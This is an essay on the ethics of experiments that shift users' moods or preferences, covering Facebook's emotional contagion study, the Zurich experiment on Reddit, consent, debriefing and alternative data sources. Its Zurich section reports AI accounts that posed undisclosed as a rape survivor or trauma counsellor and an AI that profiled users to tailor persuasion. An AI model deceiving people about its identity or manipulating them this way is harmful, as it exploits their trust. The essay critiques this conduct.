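For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from people's news feeds to test whether moods spread between friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people. One experiment hid posts with positive words, and the other hid posts with negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the person's user ID. The control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

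People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Hiding negative posts reduced negative words by a similar amount. People also wrote about 3% less when Facebook hid positive posts. Word counts don't measure mood directly, since someone may write fewer cheerful words because she has less good news to respond to.

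Facebook did not ask these people whether they wanted to take part. The paper argued that they had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Two of the paper's authors were at Cornell University, whose review board decided that the university's programme for protecting research participants did not cover the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

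In July 2014, the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not withdraw the paper. Its policy was to follow the Common Rule, the main US policy on research with human participants, but Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so.

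### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On 26 April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView told its members that researchers had been experimenting on them. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments there, by The Decoder's count, without saying that an AI wrote them.

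Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI used people's posting histories to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that comments could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions given to this AI, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

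Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes the researchers' statement that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. The researchers later apologised in full and decided not to publish.

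An ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not legally binding, and according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, the researchers did not follow it.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. But it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

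It remained unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the researchers were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the university's decision to discipline the principal investigator.

### Terms of service and lasting harm

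Critics of such experiments say that accepting terms of service is not informed consent, and they are right about the Facebook case. Someone opening an account could not have known that the company would one day hide her friends' cheerful posts to see how she reacted. Nobody told her when it happened, so she had no chance to refuse. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers who need ethics approval, sets a much higher standard by requiring participants in online studies to click on a statement of consent. Simply continuing with the study does not count as consent.

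The critics' other argument, that the harm may last, is harder to assess. An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations over one week gives little reason to expect lasting harm to most people. But about 155,000 people posted in the group that saw fewer positive posts. If one in a thousand of them, or 155 people, had become worse off by a full standard deviation, the average effect would have grown by only 0.001 standard deviations. The paper's stated requirement for inclusion was using Facebook in English, which would not exclude people with depression.

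Covert experiments also make harm hard to detect, because researchers can't easily send follow-up surveys to people who don't know they are in a study. The secrecy also prevents researchers from learning how long a shift in preferences lasts, which they need to know to estimate how preferences change over time.

The Zurich experiment may also have harmed the forum. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell asked whether people there would still trust that they were talking to other people. Explaining the study to each participant would not restore any lost trust, and might reduce it further.

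### "The platform does this anyway"

Defenders of platform experiments point out that companies constantly change feeds without asking users. If a company gives a new feed to everyone, all its users bear the risk and there is no comparison group. Giving it to a random half exposes fewer people and lets the company measure the feed's effects. It seems odd, then, to require consent for the experiment but not for the full rollout.

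In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues asked 5,873 participants across 16 studies about policies in areas such as healthcare and poverty reduction. Participants often thought it was acceptable to give everyone policy A, or to give everyone policy B, but wrong to assign the two at random to find out which worked better. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disagree in *Critical Condition* (2020), where they found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike its worst option.

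Neither result does much to justify the two disputed studies, because many people would object to one of the options in each. Few would accept a policy of hiding their friends' good news or letting software pose as a rape survivor. The Zurich team also can't claim that its comments would have appeared anyway, since the forum banned such comments.

The defence works better when the experiment compares two ordinary feeds, either of which the company might reasonably give to everyone. But even then it shows only that the experiment is no worse than the company's usual practice. If a company should ask people's permission before trying to change what they want, that applies whether or not it is collecting data.

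### Rules for universities and the gap for companies

University researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee, and consent from participants before the study starts. Committees can make exceptions. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out the conditions she would check in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The Common Rule allows committees to waive consent on broadly similar grounds. The table applies Hurst's conditions to the two cases:

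| Condition | Facebook | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are no greater than those of daily life | Probably met for most people | Not met, in Hurst's view, once an AI posed as a trauma therapist |
| No other method could answer the question | Doubtful, since Facebook could have asked for volunteers | Doubtful, since volunteers could have debated with unlabelled partners |
| The knowledge is worth going without consent | Debatable, given how indirectly word counts measure mood | Debatable, since the topic matters but the design limits what anyone can learn |
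| Researchers explain the study promptly and let people withdraw their data | The paper describes no such step | Members learned of it from the moderators after it had ended |
| The community's own authorities agree | Facebook ran the study itself | Nobody asked the moderators or Reddit |

The last condition comes from research in villages and schools, where someone has a duty to protect the group. It would have been easy to meet on Reddit. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but admits that she might not have foreseen the false identities.

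Companies face fewer requirements. The Common Rule covers research that US federal agencies fund or conduct, so it usually doesn't apply to product tests that a firm pays for itself. A joint project can go unreviewed if the company collects the data and the university regards the study as the company's, as happened with Facebook and Cornell.

University oversight has gaps too, as the Zurich case shows. Under the university's guide, research that collects only behavioural data usually falls outside the Swiss Human Research Act, so the faculty committee reviews it instead of the cantonal one. In 2025 the faculty committee's advice was not legally binding. Data protection law applies to both companies and universities. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, but her office had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo.

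A company can choose to follow the stricter rules. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and MIT obtained approval from an outside review board for the month-long trial of ChatGPT described earlier, and that all participants gave informed consent. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to run a trial, or run it privately.

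### Safeguards in a consented trial

The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots is the fullest example of what careful researchers now do. Kirk and colleagues obtained approval from the UK AI Security Institute and an Oxford ethics committee. They limited each conversation to five to ten minutes on weekdays. Participants could end any session and alert the researchers with a "Report Harm" button, though they used it only for technical problems. They also received educational material every week. At the end, the researchers explained the study's aims and provided resources about relationships with AI.

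These measures would catch an upsetting conversation more easily than a gradual change in what someone wants. A person who is slowly becoming attached to a chatbot has no reason to press a button. Most participants (93.2%) said they had enjoyed the study, but people can enjoy a chatbot designed to be appealing even if it harms them.

The trial had some effects that participants might not have expected when they signed up. Compared with the cold versions, a month with the warm ones raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Among those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

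Researchers could do more to protect participants. Kirk and colleagues screened people for attention and engagement before the trial, but they do not report excluding anyone for poor mental health. Excluding vulnerable people would protect them, but researchers would then learn nothing about those whom a commercial chatbot may harm most. Researchers could instead start with short exposures and include vulnerable people only if the early results look safe. They could also decide in advance how large a shift in attachment or mood would stop the trial.

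Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks of the study. The bonuses help keep the groups comparable, but they also give people a reason to stay when they would rather leave. Paying the bonus to anyone who leaves because of distress would remove that pressure.

In the final session of the main trial, when the researchers took their last measurements, people who had used the warm versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship. A follow-up some months later would show whether that inclination had faded and let the researchers help if it hadn't.

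### What debriefing can undo

A debriefing can correct a false belief. Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs their chatbot had created. Researchers who plan to mislead people should first test the correction in a pilot, then measure beliefs again after the debriefing in the main study.

Changes in preference may be harder to reverse, because there may be no false statement to correct. Someone who has come to enjoy talking to a chatbot about her problems has not made a factual mistake. Researchers could tell her in a debriefing that her group became more inclined to choose an AI, and she could decide what to make of that. Shi and colleagues suggest that chatbots could encourage users to turn to other people as well. This might also help after a trial.

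Some consequences of an experiment are easier to reverse than a change in taste. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. In a study like this, researchers can offer to return the money if a participant regrets giving it.

### Can people judge the change afterwards?

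When participants say after a trial that they are glad they took part, the trial may have influenced their answer by changing them. Like Bob in the conspiracy-theory example, they may approve of the exposure only because it converted them, and that kind of approval can't justify the exposure.

Consent given beforehand avoids this problem, but a person can agree to the risk of becoming attached to a chatbot without really knowing what the attachment would be like. This hardly matters if the shift is small and temporary, but if it is large and lasting, she is deciding for her future self, whose wishes may differ from her current ones.

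Researchers can use random assignment to partly check whether people approve of a shift only because they were exposed to it. After the trial, researchers could describe the shift to both groups and ask whether people would be glad to have it happen to them. Suppose 80% of the exposed group say yes, but only 50% of the control group do. Because the groups were alike at the start, at least 30% of the exposed group must approve only because of the exposure. If 80% of both groups said yes, the approval would be much more convincing.

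Researchers could ask a separate sample the same question before starting, and drop the trial if most people would not want the change. Participants' regret afterwards also deserves more weight than their approval, because exposure to something seems more likely to make people favour it than to turn them against it.

### Agreeing to be misled

People can agree to take part in a study without knowing exactly what it tests. Under the Common Rule, researchers may deceive adults in some low-risk behavioural studies without a full review if the participants agree beforehand that they may be misled about the study's purpose. Members of an opt-in panel could similarly agree that their feed or chatbot might change at some point during the year, within stated limits, and that they would learn the details afterwards.

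The agreement has to describe the worst that could happen. "We may change the order of your posts" would not cover an AI that pretends to have survived a rape. Members must also be able to leave at any time without giving up their accounts. They will probably be more trusting than the average user, so the results may not apply to everyone, but consent is usually worth this limitation.

### Less intrusive sources of evidence

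Researchers can sometimes avoid exposing anyone to a new influence:

| Method | Where the variation comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tools | Volunteers install software that re-ranks their feed at random | Seldom covers phone apps, and the platform keeps adapting underneath |
| Natural experiments | A fault, a shortage or a staggered launch changes exposure | Researchers can't choose the exposure or measure preferences beforehand |
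| Data from platforms | The company has already varied the exposure in its own tests | The records contain behaviour but rarely preferences |

Browser tools let outsiders run randomised trials without the company's permission, as in the study that moved hostile posts up or down people's feeds on X. These trials still influence people, so they need consent and debriefing like any other, but volunteers can withdraw by uninstalling the software.

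Studying natural experiments or old records doesn't shift anyone's preferences, but it can raise privacy problems. The Retraction Watch article *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who withdrew a paper based on public posts after it distressed the community they had studied. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

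The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain data that companies would otherwise keep private. This access covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator vets each application, and the research must concern systemic risks, such as effects on elections or mental health. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of data that researchers may request include individual exposure histories and A/B test results.

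Getting the data may still require enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It is also less clear how the law applies to chatbots, which don't fit neatly into its categories of platform and search engine.

Access to A/B tests would partly solve the ethical problem, because the company has already exposed people at random and further analysis exposes nobody else. The law lets researchers request existing data, but it does not require a company to run a test for them or to ask users what they want. To learn about preferences, researchers would have to survey some of the people in those tests, with their consent and the company's help.
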